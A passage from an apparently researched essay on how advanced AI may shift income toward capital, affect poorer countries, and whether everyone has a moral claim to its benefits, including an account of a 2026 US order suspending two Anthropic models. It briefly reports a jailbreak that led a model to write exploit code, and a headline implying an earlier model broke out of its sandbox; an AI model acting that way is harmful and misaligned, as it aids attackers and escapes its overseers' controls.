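| 1.25 | 40% | 63% | 81% |
| 2 | 40% | 87% | 98.5% |

Adding machines raises labour's share of income when machines and workers complement each other (*σ* below 1), because workers become scarce and valuable. If machines can easily replace workers (*σ* above 1), capital's share approaches 100%, as long as capital per worker grows without limit.

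Wages can be high even if labour's share of income is tiny. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 2 and 100 times as much capital, output rises about 21-fold and wages rise 4.6-fold, while labour's share falls from 60% to 13%. Workers in this example become much richer but much less important to the economy, which is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

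### The argument over Piketty and AI

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, started a dispute about whether advanced AI will concentrate wealth. The economist Thomas Piketty had argued that, without strong redistribution, wealth keeps concentrating because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when machines and workers mostly needed each other. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But they expect advanced AI and robots to make capital a close enough substitute for labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1) that Piketty's argument will hold in the future.

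Income would then depend on ownership, which is far more unequal than pay. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at around 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and got the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

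They conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. A single country would struggle to impose one because investors could shift their capital abroad. If they put all new money abroad, they would need about a decade at a 5% return to have twice as much capital there as at home, but only a year at a 100% return.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share could rise a long way. He doubts that it would approach 100%, because investors stop adding capital once the return no longer covers depreciation plus what they want for waiting. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on extra capital falls as capital grows, but never below 16%. If machines lose 10% of their value a year and savers want 4%, investors need only 14%, so investment continues forever and labour's share goes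 to zero. If rapid progress makes machines obsolete faster, so that they lose 20% a year, investors need 24%. They then stop when capital reaches nine times its starting level, at which point capital's share is two-thirds. This objection is serious because the fast progress that makes AI good at replacing workers also makes last year's chips worth less.

Albrecht also treats perfect substitution between machines and workers as a separate way for labour's share of income to fall to zero. In the formula, though, workers still earn a fixed wage under perfect substitution, and their share approaches zero only if capital keeps growing. He argues more convincingly that a tax that discourages investment lowers wages as long as workers still benefit from having more machines to work with.

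Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter so much. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he asks why anyone should mind who owns the robots if the robots supply everyone with everything, and says today's property laws seem unlikely to survive such a change. But having plenty of goods would not give people a say over the machines that produce them, and obedient machines would help owners defend their property very effectively. Thompson's better argument is that people want other people. Americans found new work that nobody had foreseen as the share working in agriculture fell from about 81% in 1810 to 1% two centuries later, and some future jobs might exist just because customers want a human to do them.

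Trammell models this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In the model, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ), where *K* is now the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of things that only humans can provide, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can add up to ten times as much satisfaction, but each extra unit adds less. If *L* stays at 1, labour's share of spending is about 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. A mild taste for things that only humans can provide could, in theory, leave workers with nearly all the income.

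He doesn't expect this to happen. People may never get enough of some machine-made things, such as extra years of life. Governments may never get enough weapons, because each wants more than its enemies have. Human performances also take time to watch, and people may prefer to spend that time on far better artificial entertainment. Even if labour's share of income stayed high, a few stars might take most of it.

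Everybody else might not earn enough to live on. Trade theory suggests that there is usually some wage at which a person is worth employing, but that wage could be too low to buy food. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a reply to the original essay, Paul Crowley asks why anyone would employ him if a model did everything he does better, faster and for less than it costs him to eat.

### Labour's share today

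American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report. This year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers get less than half. A separate official series of workers' share, which begins in 1947, fell from 53.7% in the first quarter to a record low of 52.9% in the second, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). Its average for this decade is about 55.6%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026).

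These figures fit the story about capital but are weak evidence for it. Labour's share was about 58% in 1970 and has mostly been falling since, so much of the decline happened before modern AI existed. Common Dreams also points to weaker unions, globalisation, mergers and tax policy. Elise Gould, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, attributes the decline mainly to workers' lack of bargaining power. AI could be adding to it through record profits at technology companies, even if it has not yet replaced many workers.

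Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment, so a boom in short-lived chips could also lower labour's share without making any owner richer. But Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that when new technology changes labour's share, the share moves in the same direction whether or not depreciation is subtracted from income (cited in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, 2014).

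Studies of individual workers give less cause for alarm so far. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that people took up chatbots quickly but their earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years. Elsewhere, AI is associated with job growth in some European occupations and job losses in some American regions.

### Reasons for doubt

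Competition is the best reason to doubt that a first mover would take over. The leading American companies are only months apart, and each can study what the others release. Competition also makes it harder for a small group to have abilities that nobody else has. But a government could give orders to several companies in its own country, and a head of state who wants loyal AI needs only one willing supplier. Competition is also one of the main causes of gradual disempowerment, since firms replace people with AI largely because their rivals do.

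Open-weight models have a similar effect. If outsiders can download something nearly as good as the best model a few months later, a first mover has less time to use its advantage, and a would-be dictator faces opponents with strong AI of their own. But an opposition party with the weights of a huge model and no data centre can't do much with them. Free models could also hold down developers' profits and leave governments with less AI revenue, which would weaken the intelligence curse. So far, though, closed developers still take most of the money, and cheaper models might just move the profits to whoever owns the chips and power stations.

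Slow adoption is a different reason for doubt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners first had to redesign them. After a method is invented, companies still have to build reliable products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change. This takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI systems and to move into jobs supervising them. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because this would concentrate power.

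If they are right about the speed, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse would take decades, and people would have time for the kind of resistance Jedlička expects. Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ enormously on this point. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say this is largely because AI researchers usually assume AGI and most economists don't. They add that the low forecasts consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4, which today's models far surpass. Even so, obstacles to adoption may well persist, since a hospital's legal duties, for example, don't change when a better model comes out.

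Slow adoption across the economy offers less protection against a first mover or a coup. A developer can use AI in its own research long before hospitals and schools adopt it, and a coup requires automation in only a few places, such as the army, the police and the offices around the head of government.

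## What would happen to countries that do not build the leading systems?

Most countries have no leading AI developer and little prospect of one. Their citizens cannot vote for the government that regulates the strongest models, and their own governments can tax only a little of the income from those models. They do have customers, raw materials and cheap labour that richer economies want. AI could make that labour much less valuable, and these countries would be buying an essential service from companies that a foreign government can order to stop selling to them.

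### Cheap labour

Poor countries that grew quickly in the past sixty years mostly did so by exporting goods and services produced by low-paid workers. South Korea and Taiwan began with textiles and simple assembly, China and Vietnam followed, and India and the Philippines sold office work by telephone and internet. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that AI could reverse these gains. It tends to reduce the need for labour, which is the resource poor countries have most of, and for the raw materials that many of them export. It also favours companies that capture a whole market, and most of those companies are in rich countries.

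Suppose a call-centre agent in Manila earns $3 an hour and handles six calls an hour, so each call costs 50 cents in wages. An agent in Ohio who works at the same pace for $24 an hour costs $4 a call, and that $3.50 difference is why the job is in Manila. If an AI system handles a call for 20 cents, the job leaves Manila, and the agent there would have to accept $1.20 an hour to compete.

Factory work may last longer than office work. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) expect routine office work in highly digitised workplaces to go early because it is already in a form software can handle, while many physical jobs are safe until reliable robots become cheap. That would hurt the Philippines before Bangladesh. The poorest countries, where most people farm, have few office jobs to lose, but they would lose a route out of poverty that other countries took before them.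 That route was already narrowing before modern AI. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), Dani Rodrik found that opportunities to industrialise were running out sooner, and at lower incomes, for developing countries than they had for countries that industrialised earlier.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) report on Asia and the Pacific, *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), raises a related worry that AI could end decades in which poorer countries were catching up with richer ones. UNDP puts more weight on how unevenly countries can use the technology, since they differ so much in electricity, internet connections, skills and institutions. About a quarter of the region's people are still offline. Cables and schools would solve much of the problem if UNDP is right, but if Korinek and Stiglitz are right, a country with good versions of both could still lose the export industry that paid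 for them.

### Profits and computers abroad

A call centre in Manila pays wages in the Philippines, and its owners and workers pay tax there. When an AI subscription replaces it, most of the money goes abroad. Under the usual international rules, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a substantial presence there, such as an office or a factory. Governments can still charge sales tax on the subscription. Some have also taxed foreign technology companies' revenue, but this risks retaliation. India abolished its levy on foreign online advertising in 2025 during trade talks with the United States.

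For most countries, the computers used for AI are abroad as well. University of Oxford researchers, whose figures the New York Times published in June 2025, found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations could use for AI work. In Epoch AI's data on large AI computing clusters from spring 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The Epoch data covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and companies have built much more since, so the exact shares may now be different.

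A country can use AI without owning any of this as long as someone will sell it access. In June 2026, the American government showed that such sales can stop quickly.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable went on general sale, while Mythos, the less restricted version, went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive told the company to suspend all use of both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites an Axios report that the company would need a licence for any "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of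 the models.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including American citizens, who could legally have kept using them. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Its other models stayed available.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but it gave enough detail for others to check its claim. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, and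 that the government had not followed one.

The June order lasted eighteen days. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this on social media. Fable came back worldwide the next day.

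The US government still influences model releases. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to new models that matter for national security. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI objected to making such arrangements permanent.

Foreign institutions waited much longer than American ones for Anthropic's Mythos models. During the shutdown, early testers such as the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept a preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had none, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA obtained Mythos 5 only in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Bloomberg, 2026). By then Mythos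 5.1 was out, but ENISA could not use it. Anthropic had limited that version to a set of American organisations while it coordinated with the government on wider access, according to tbreak (2026), a technology site in the United Arab Emirates.

Even Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, did not receive Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Any such shift has since partly reversed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute tested the next version before its November release. Organisations can now apply to use that version.

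These delays matter because Mythos finds security flaws that defenders need to fix. Anthropic previewed it in April, and ENISA got a version in September. If open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months, attackers could have had something comparable to the preview in August. The lag may be longer for hacking than for other abilities, but a defender who waits five months loses most of the head start that restricted access is supposed to provide.

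The order treated a bank in Mumbai and a hospital in Nairobi alike, as Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* points out, and neither had any say in it. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, reports that the order prompted proposals in India for a $5 billion annual fund and calls to embrace open-source models. Indian customers can now have Claude process their requests inside India, according to Business Today's *Anthropic Claude models get local inference in India via Amazon Bedrock*, which helps them follow rules on where data must stay. But an order like June's would still cut them off, because it applied to users based on their nationality, wherever the server was.

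### Rules for chips

Countries that want to run their own models need chips, and most advanced AI chips depend on American technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company based in a restricted country.

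The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. That is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, which score about 15,800 each. Chinese companies are the main target, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule uses a list of countries under American arms embargoes, which also includes Afghanistan, Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies from Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries, therefore face the same limit as Chinese companies.

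Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian one can, which pushes Indonesia towards renting computing power. The same rule rescinds a Biden administration plan to require licences worldwide and control exports of some model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Most other countries therefore face lighter restrictions than they might have.

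### Three futures

Lechuga López and Lara are concerned mainly with what happens when AI decides who gets loans, insurance, contracts and public help, and less with who sells it. They call a person economically invisible if such systems cannot reliably check her identity, her transactions, the quality of her work or the risk of dealing with her. A woman who sells tomatoes for cash in Kampala may be an excellent borrower, but an automated lender turns her down because she has no accounts to examine. Without the loan she builds no repayment record, so the next lender turns her down too, and she loses access to credit even though AI has not replaced her work.

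The paper describes three possible futures for the "Global South", its shorthand for regions with large populations, low incomes, weaker institutions and little control over important technology.

In the best case, people get the same benefits from AI wherever they live. A village clinic gets the same diagnostic help as a hospital in Boston, and governments use AI to reduce corruption and waste. Some evidence supports this. In 2020 Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no register of who they were. In a 2022 paper in Nature, Emily Aiken and colleagues used machine learning on mobile phone records to find them. Their method missed 4–21% fewer eligible people than the geographical methods the government had considered. However, it missed 9–35% more than a full social register would have, and it could not find anybody without a phone.

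In the worst future, rich economies no longer need most of the world's people. Colonial powers exploited their subjects but depended on their labour, whereas an automated economy might need only land and minerals and could obtain them with few local workers. There is little direct evidence for this so far, and the paper's case rests on argument rather than measurement. Companies still compete hard for customers in India and still hire there. People in bypassed countries could also still grow food and trade with their neighbours. Countries that need export earnings to buy fuel, fertiliser and medicine face the greatest danger, because they cannot live on local trade alone.

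*After the control problem* treats a middle case as most likely, in which existing inequality gets worse without a clear break. Well-connected people everywhere gain from AI, including the rich in poor countries, while informal workers slowly lose access to the systems that hand out credit and contracts. This case fits current evidence best. Kotak Bank and Axis Bank in India already use Claude, so a Mumbai banker may have more in common with a New York banker than with a street seller outside his office. National averages would hide this, since a country's adoption figures can rise quickly while half its people are left out.

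### What outsiders could share

Benefit sharing means giving people or countries outside the leading projects access to AI, its inputs or its proceeds. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide it by what changes hands:

| Shared | Examples | Advantage for the recipient | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Computing power, data, training methods, skilled staff | It can build or adapt its own systems | Donors have little control over how it uses them |
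| Access | Apps, connections to a hosted model, open-weight models | People can benefit without building anything | A company can withdraw a hosted model |
| Proceeds | Cash, company shares, a global fund | It can spend the money on whatever it needs most | It gains no influence over AI |

The best way to share AI's benefits with other countries depends on the motive. Someone who wants to reduce poverty will find cash or useful apps attractive. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues cite a trend that would still leave 590 million in 2030. There is more reason to share chips, data and training if the aim is technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to shape the systems it relies on, because a monthly payment would leave the country as dependent as before.

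Governments may also share for their own advantage, to win allies and customers or to persuade other countries to accept safety rules. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. That month China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, and Chinese companies have given away many of the best open-weight models. A poor country can gain from this rivalry by using each side's offer to seek better terms from the other. But a donor can later use what it supplies to extract concessions. Dennis and colleagues list coercion as one of five problems with benefit sharing, and June's order has made the threat more credible, even though the US government was not using it to bargain with other governments.

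### Sharing with limits

Sharing can also spread dangerous abilities. One answer is to offer it in return for meeting safety standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and colleagues, proposes that an international body certify countries whose AI rules meet agreed safety standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to send them specialised chips. Dennis and colleagues discuss a gentler version, which rewards countries with benefits for following safety protocols.

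Nuclear power provides a precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in exchange for help with peaceful uses. But such help can be misused. India, which never signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Unlike a reactor supplier, an AI supplier can share a model while holding back some of its capabilities. Fable and Mythos already work this way. A poor country's hospitals could use a hosted model that refuses to help design pathogens, and the supplier could watch for misuse. This protection disappears if the supplier hands over the weights, since users can strip out the safeguards. Hosted access is therefore the safest form of sharing, but also the easiest to withdraw. A contract could reduce this problem by listing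 the few reasons the supplier may suspend service and requiring notice except in an emergency.

### Five hundred processors

Suppose a donor offers a low-income country of 20 million people a year's use of 500 H100 chips in a foreign data centre. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the year's use costs about $8.8 million, or 44 cents per person. The health ministry uses some of the chips to run an open-weight model that answers medical questions by phone.

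If everybody asks ten questions a year and each takes 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model has to process a trillion tokens. A chip that averages 500 tokens a second processes about 16 billion a year, so 63 chips would be enough if demand were steady. To handle peaks three times as high, the ministry needs about 190. Universities could use the other 310 to adapt models to local languages, which foreign companies have little commercial reason to do well.

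If one question in a hundred saves somebody a $5 trip to a clinic, the service saves $10 million and covers the cost of all 500 chips. But if only a quarter of the people can connect, the saving falls to $2.5 million while the donor's bill stays the same. The donor would then do more good by spending the money on phone masts first. This supports the advice of Dennis and colleagues to start with basic digital infrastructure and applications for development, which are useful under almost any forecast and carry little risk.

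The chips that answer medical questions could also help the interior ministry track opposition politicians, or officials might quietly rent them to a foreign company. Five hundred H100s are below the American limit of about 760, so that rule might not apply. A donor could reduce both risks by paying for named services and having an independent auditor check the usage records. The additional risk of a catastrophic attack seems small, since a capable criminal can already rent chips commercially.

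Even if the scheme worked well, it would not make the country an AI power. Leading developers train models on 100,000 chips or more, so 500 chips is at most half a percent of what one of them uses. The donor could also end the arrangement. Putting the chips inside the country would make that harder, but the country would then need about 0.7 megawatts of reliable electricity, engineers to maintain the chips and probably replacements within several years. Prepaid contracts with two suppliers under different governments might give the country more security for less money.

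### Could the market do it?

All this may be unnecessary if AI spreads by itself. Software is easier to export than factories, and Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing could be redundant, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries. Prices are also falling. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 in September and now charges $40 for Fable 5.2. At that price, a 1,000-word answer costs about five cents, and smaller models are far cheaper.

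AI use is growing quickly in poor countries, but from such a low base that the gap with rich countries can still widen. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. If usage rises by 40% in a country where 2% of people use AI, and by 10% in one where 40% do, the first gains 0.8 percentage points and the second gains 4.

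Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* found that the gap was widening. Between the first and second halves of that year, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 22.9% to 24.7% in the Global North and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the Global South. Both groups gained but slowly diverged, much like the middle case in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*. Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot with open weights, two to four times as much as people elsewhere, so free models do reach people whom paid ones miss.

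Open weights are also the best protection against another order like June's. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A hospital in Nairobi that has downloaded one can therefore keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. But the hospital still needs chips to run the model, and it has no claim to the next version. A handful of companies, most of them Chinese, decide whether to publish new versions, and they could stop as soon as giving models away no longer suits them or their governments.

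## Does everyone have a moral claim to a share?

A hospital in Nairobi has no legal right to the next open-weight model, but its patients might have a moral claim to the benefits of advanced AI. If a person has a moral claim to something, whoever withholds it wrongs her, even if no court would agree. Such a claim would still hold once a developer knows it has won the race and no longer has a selfish reason to share.

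### Payment for bearing the risk

A superintelligence that went badly wrong could kill people who had nothing to do with building it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger without having agreed to it. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also get a commensurate share of the gains if things go well. Everyone alive at the time would face the same danger, so everyone would have a claim.

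They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which asks policymakers to consider compensating people for harm they might suffer from someone else's activity, as well as for harm they do suffer. Courts normally order compensation after the harm, as when a driver injures a pedestrian. That doesn't work if the victim is dead or the culprit can't afford to pay. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that states must hold people to account when AI violates the right to life. It says designers can't avoid responsibility by saying the result was unpredictable, and that going ahead despite a grave risk should make them more responsible. The paper concedes that this may be moot if a superintelligence ended humanity.

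People exposed to AI risks have few other protections. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed primary responsibility for most AI risks on developers and on governments and other rule-makers. The public also depends on specialists in aviation and medicine, but those fields have mandatory standards and liability laws. For AI, comparable protections are new or missing.

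How much would developers owe? Suppose the chance of a fatal catastrophe is *p* and each life counts as *V* dollars. The girl's expected loss is *pV*. She can collect only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, so the payment has to be *pV*/(1 − *p*). With *V* at $1 million for everybody, the sums are:

| Chance of catastrophe | Payment per person | Total for 8 billion people |
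|---|---|---|
| 10% | $111,111 | $889 trillion |
| 1% | $10,101 | $81 trillion |
| 0.01% | $100 | $800 billion |
| 0.0001% | $1 | $8 billion |

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a 10% risk would create a debt too large to pay off without superintelligence. If the risk were one in a million, developers would owe each person a dollar. Someone who thinks AI is safe can therefore accept the principle and conclude that outsiders have almost no claim.

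"Commensurate" could also mean that someone who bears one eight-billionth of the risk should get one eight-billionth of the gains, however small the risk is. This reading is far more generous but harder to defend. People who live near a chemical plant may deserve compensation for the danger, but few of us think the danger makes them owners of the plant.

Bostrom and colleagues add that the principle could discourage worthwhile risks. Suppose an invention costs its developer 5, earns it 10, brings the rest of the world another 90 and causes expected harm of 20. The world would gain 75 overall. But if the developer had to pay for the harm and couldn't charge for the benefit to others, it would lose 15, so it wouldn't build the invention. Charging inventors for harm without crediting them for the benefits to others can therefore be worse than doing neither.

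The girl might also be better off taking the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would add years on average if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42. His later models account for safety research and people's dislike of gambling with their lives, and in those models it is often better to delay.

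The argument that people who gain on balance need no compensation applies to the girl only if the new medicine reaches her village. If it doesn't, and she could otherwise expect to live 60 more years, a 10% risk of death takes six years off her life expectancy and she gets nothing in return. Bostrom mostly leaves the question of who receives the benefits outside the paper's scope. Yet he also argues that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, which is true only if they get a share. A surgeon also asks for the patient's consent first. Operating on a competent adult without it wrongs her, even if she recovers and is paid afterwards.

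Compensation would normally come from whoever creates the danger, but Bostrom is reluctant to require this for AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes letting investors worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Wei Dai objected that this would reward company leaders and early investors for making extinction more likely. According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a LessWrong post, Bostrom replied that governments don't currently tax people for increasing such risks, and that it might be bad to punish them retroactively for following existing incentives. He thinks moral praise and blame are more appropriate. His objection to retroactive punishment is fair when nobody could have foreseen the penalty, but governments could announce a charge in advance.

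### Five wider arguments

The argument from risk would give nobody a claim to a perfectly safe technology. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue on broader grounds that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from technologies that are both transformative and enormously valuable, as they expect advanced AI to be. The benefit has to be something a person can use, such as a service or a payment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh both work at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives only their own views.

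They distinguish this from a claim to a say in how the technology is governed, which they think people probably also have. A company could easily grant one without the other. In an example from Bostrom's plan, three kinds of share all pay out profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each.

Two inventions show how much it can matter whether a useful technology is shared. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and hid the instrument under surgical drapes while they used it. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps had become standard. By contrast, when the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company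 let other manufacturers use its patent for free. The belt has saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The comparison is a strong argument against secrecy but a weaker one for sharing profits, since Volvo gave up royalties but went on selling cars. A modern patent would also have solved the problem with the forceps, because an inventor has to publish the design to get a patent and loses the exclusive right after about 20 years.

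#### Human rights

Governments have already endorsed something close to a universal claim. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, from 1948, gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed it because they thought countries needed access to science in order to develop. A 1966 treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, contains a similar right and binds the countries that ratify it. The United States, home of the three leading AI companies, signed the treaty but never ratified it.

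Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the more modest idea that people have rights to the basics of a decent life, such as food, healthcare and education. If a technology is the only or best feasible way to provide these, people who lack them have a claim to it. They don't think AI is necessary in this sense for most purposes yet, but it would be if a model were the only source of competent medical care within a day's walk.

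The paper argues that when governments can't or won't act on human rights, the duty passes to those most able to help. This is its reply to a company that might object that human rights are a government's responsibility. The claim weakens as people get closer to having the basics and ends when they have them. A family with good food, schools and doctors can't use it to demand a better AI tutor. But the basics can come to include more, because what counts as decent healthcare depends partly on what medicine can do.

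#### Beneficence

Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. If you can do something extraordinarily good while giving up little, you ought to do it. Many people accept this even if they reject the stricter view that we must always bring about the best possible results. About 800 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them ten AI answers a year, at five cents an answer, would cost about $400 million, a small sum for companies that spend billions on their models.

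Critics can point out that building those models took enormous effort and money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that this burden is still minor relative to the possible gain for the whole world. But the same reasoning seems to imply that a person must die to save a thousand strangers, since one death is a small loss relative to that gain, and few people think morality requires this. A better reply is that letting more people use a finished model costs much less than building it.

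Beneficence may not give anyone a *claim* to a share. A rich woman who ought to give to charity can usually choose which one, and she doesn't wrong the charities she passes over. The argument from beneficence applies to any benefit and any recipient, but it may show only that developers ought to share, not that they owe something to each person.

#### The luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Luck egalitarians think it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Access to steam power, electricity and the internet helped determine which countries became rich, and AI could matter at least as much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that the people who control AI should help make life chances fairer.

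They focus on technology rather than cash because, they say, rich countries aren't making the necessary transfers, so other ways of helping matter more. They have less to say to someone who agrees that the situation is unfair but denies that unfairness alone creates a duty for people who didn't cause it. They reply mainly that fairness matters a lot in ordinary moral life and that duties of justice can have other sources.

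This argument applies to all advanced technologies, even after everyone has the basics. But it gives a claim only to people who are worse off than others, so a well-off Swiss dentist would have none. A world in which nobody had the technology would also satisfy it, so it works best alongside beneficence.

#### Shared knowledge

AI developers depend on other people's work. Gottfried Leibniz and George Boole worked out the binary arithmetic and logic behind digital computers long before anyone could build one. Today's developers also need schools, power grids, miners and huge amounts of public writing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who draw on these shared resources should give something back, and that publishing research may not be enough, because some results are too dangerous to publish and people need health and education to contribute to science in future.

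The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that benefiting from other people's efforts puts us in their debt. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone for a day. In Nozick's view, a man who has enjoyed listening from his window doesn't have to give up a day when his turn comes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers, unlike this passive listener, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell products based on it.

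That is a good answer, but it doesn't show that everyone has contributed. The paper itself raises the cases of small children and people on remote islands, and argues that because nobody can work out who contributed what, the best practical course is to benefit everyone. That may be a sensible way to run a fund, but it doesn't give the islander a claim of her own. If people were paid according to their contributions, much of the money might go to those who write a lot in English online, many of whom are already well off. To cover everyone, the argument probably also needs the premise that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common.

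#### Economic injustice

Some philosophers think that principles of justice apply wherever people cooperate under shared, enforced rules that they can't realistically escape. The world economy has such rules, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that some of them are unjust. If a dictator seizes a country's mines, for example, foreign companies can usually buy the minerals from him legally. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poor ones to foreign competition. About 650 million people go hungry, and about 150 million children have stunted growth.

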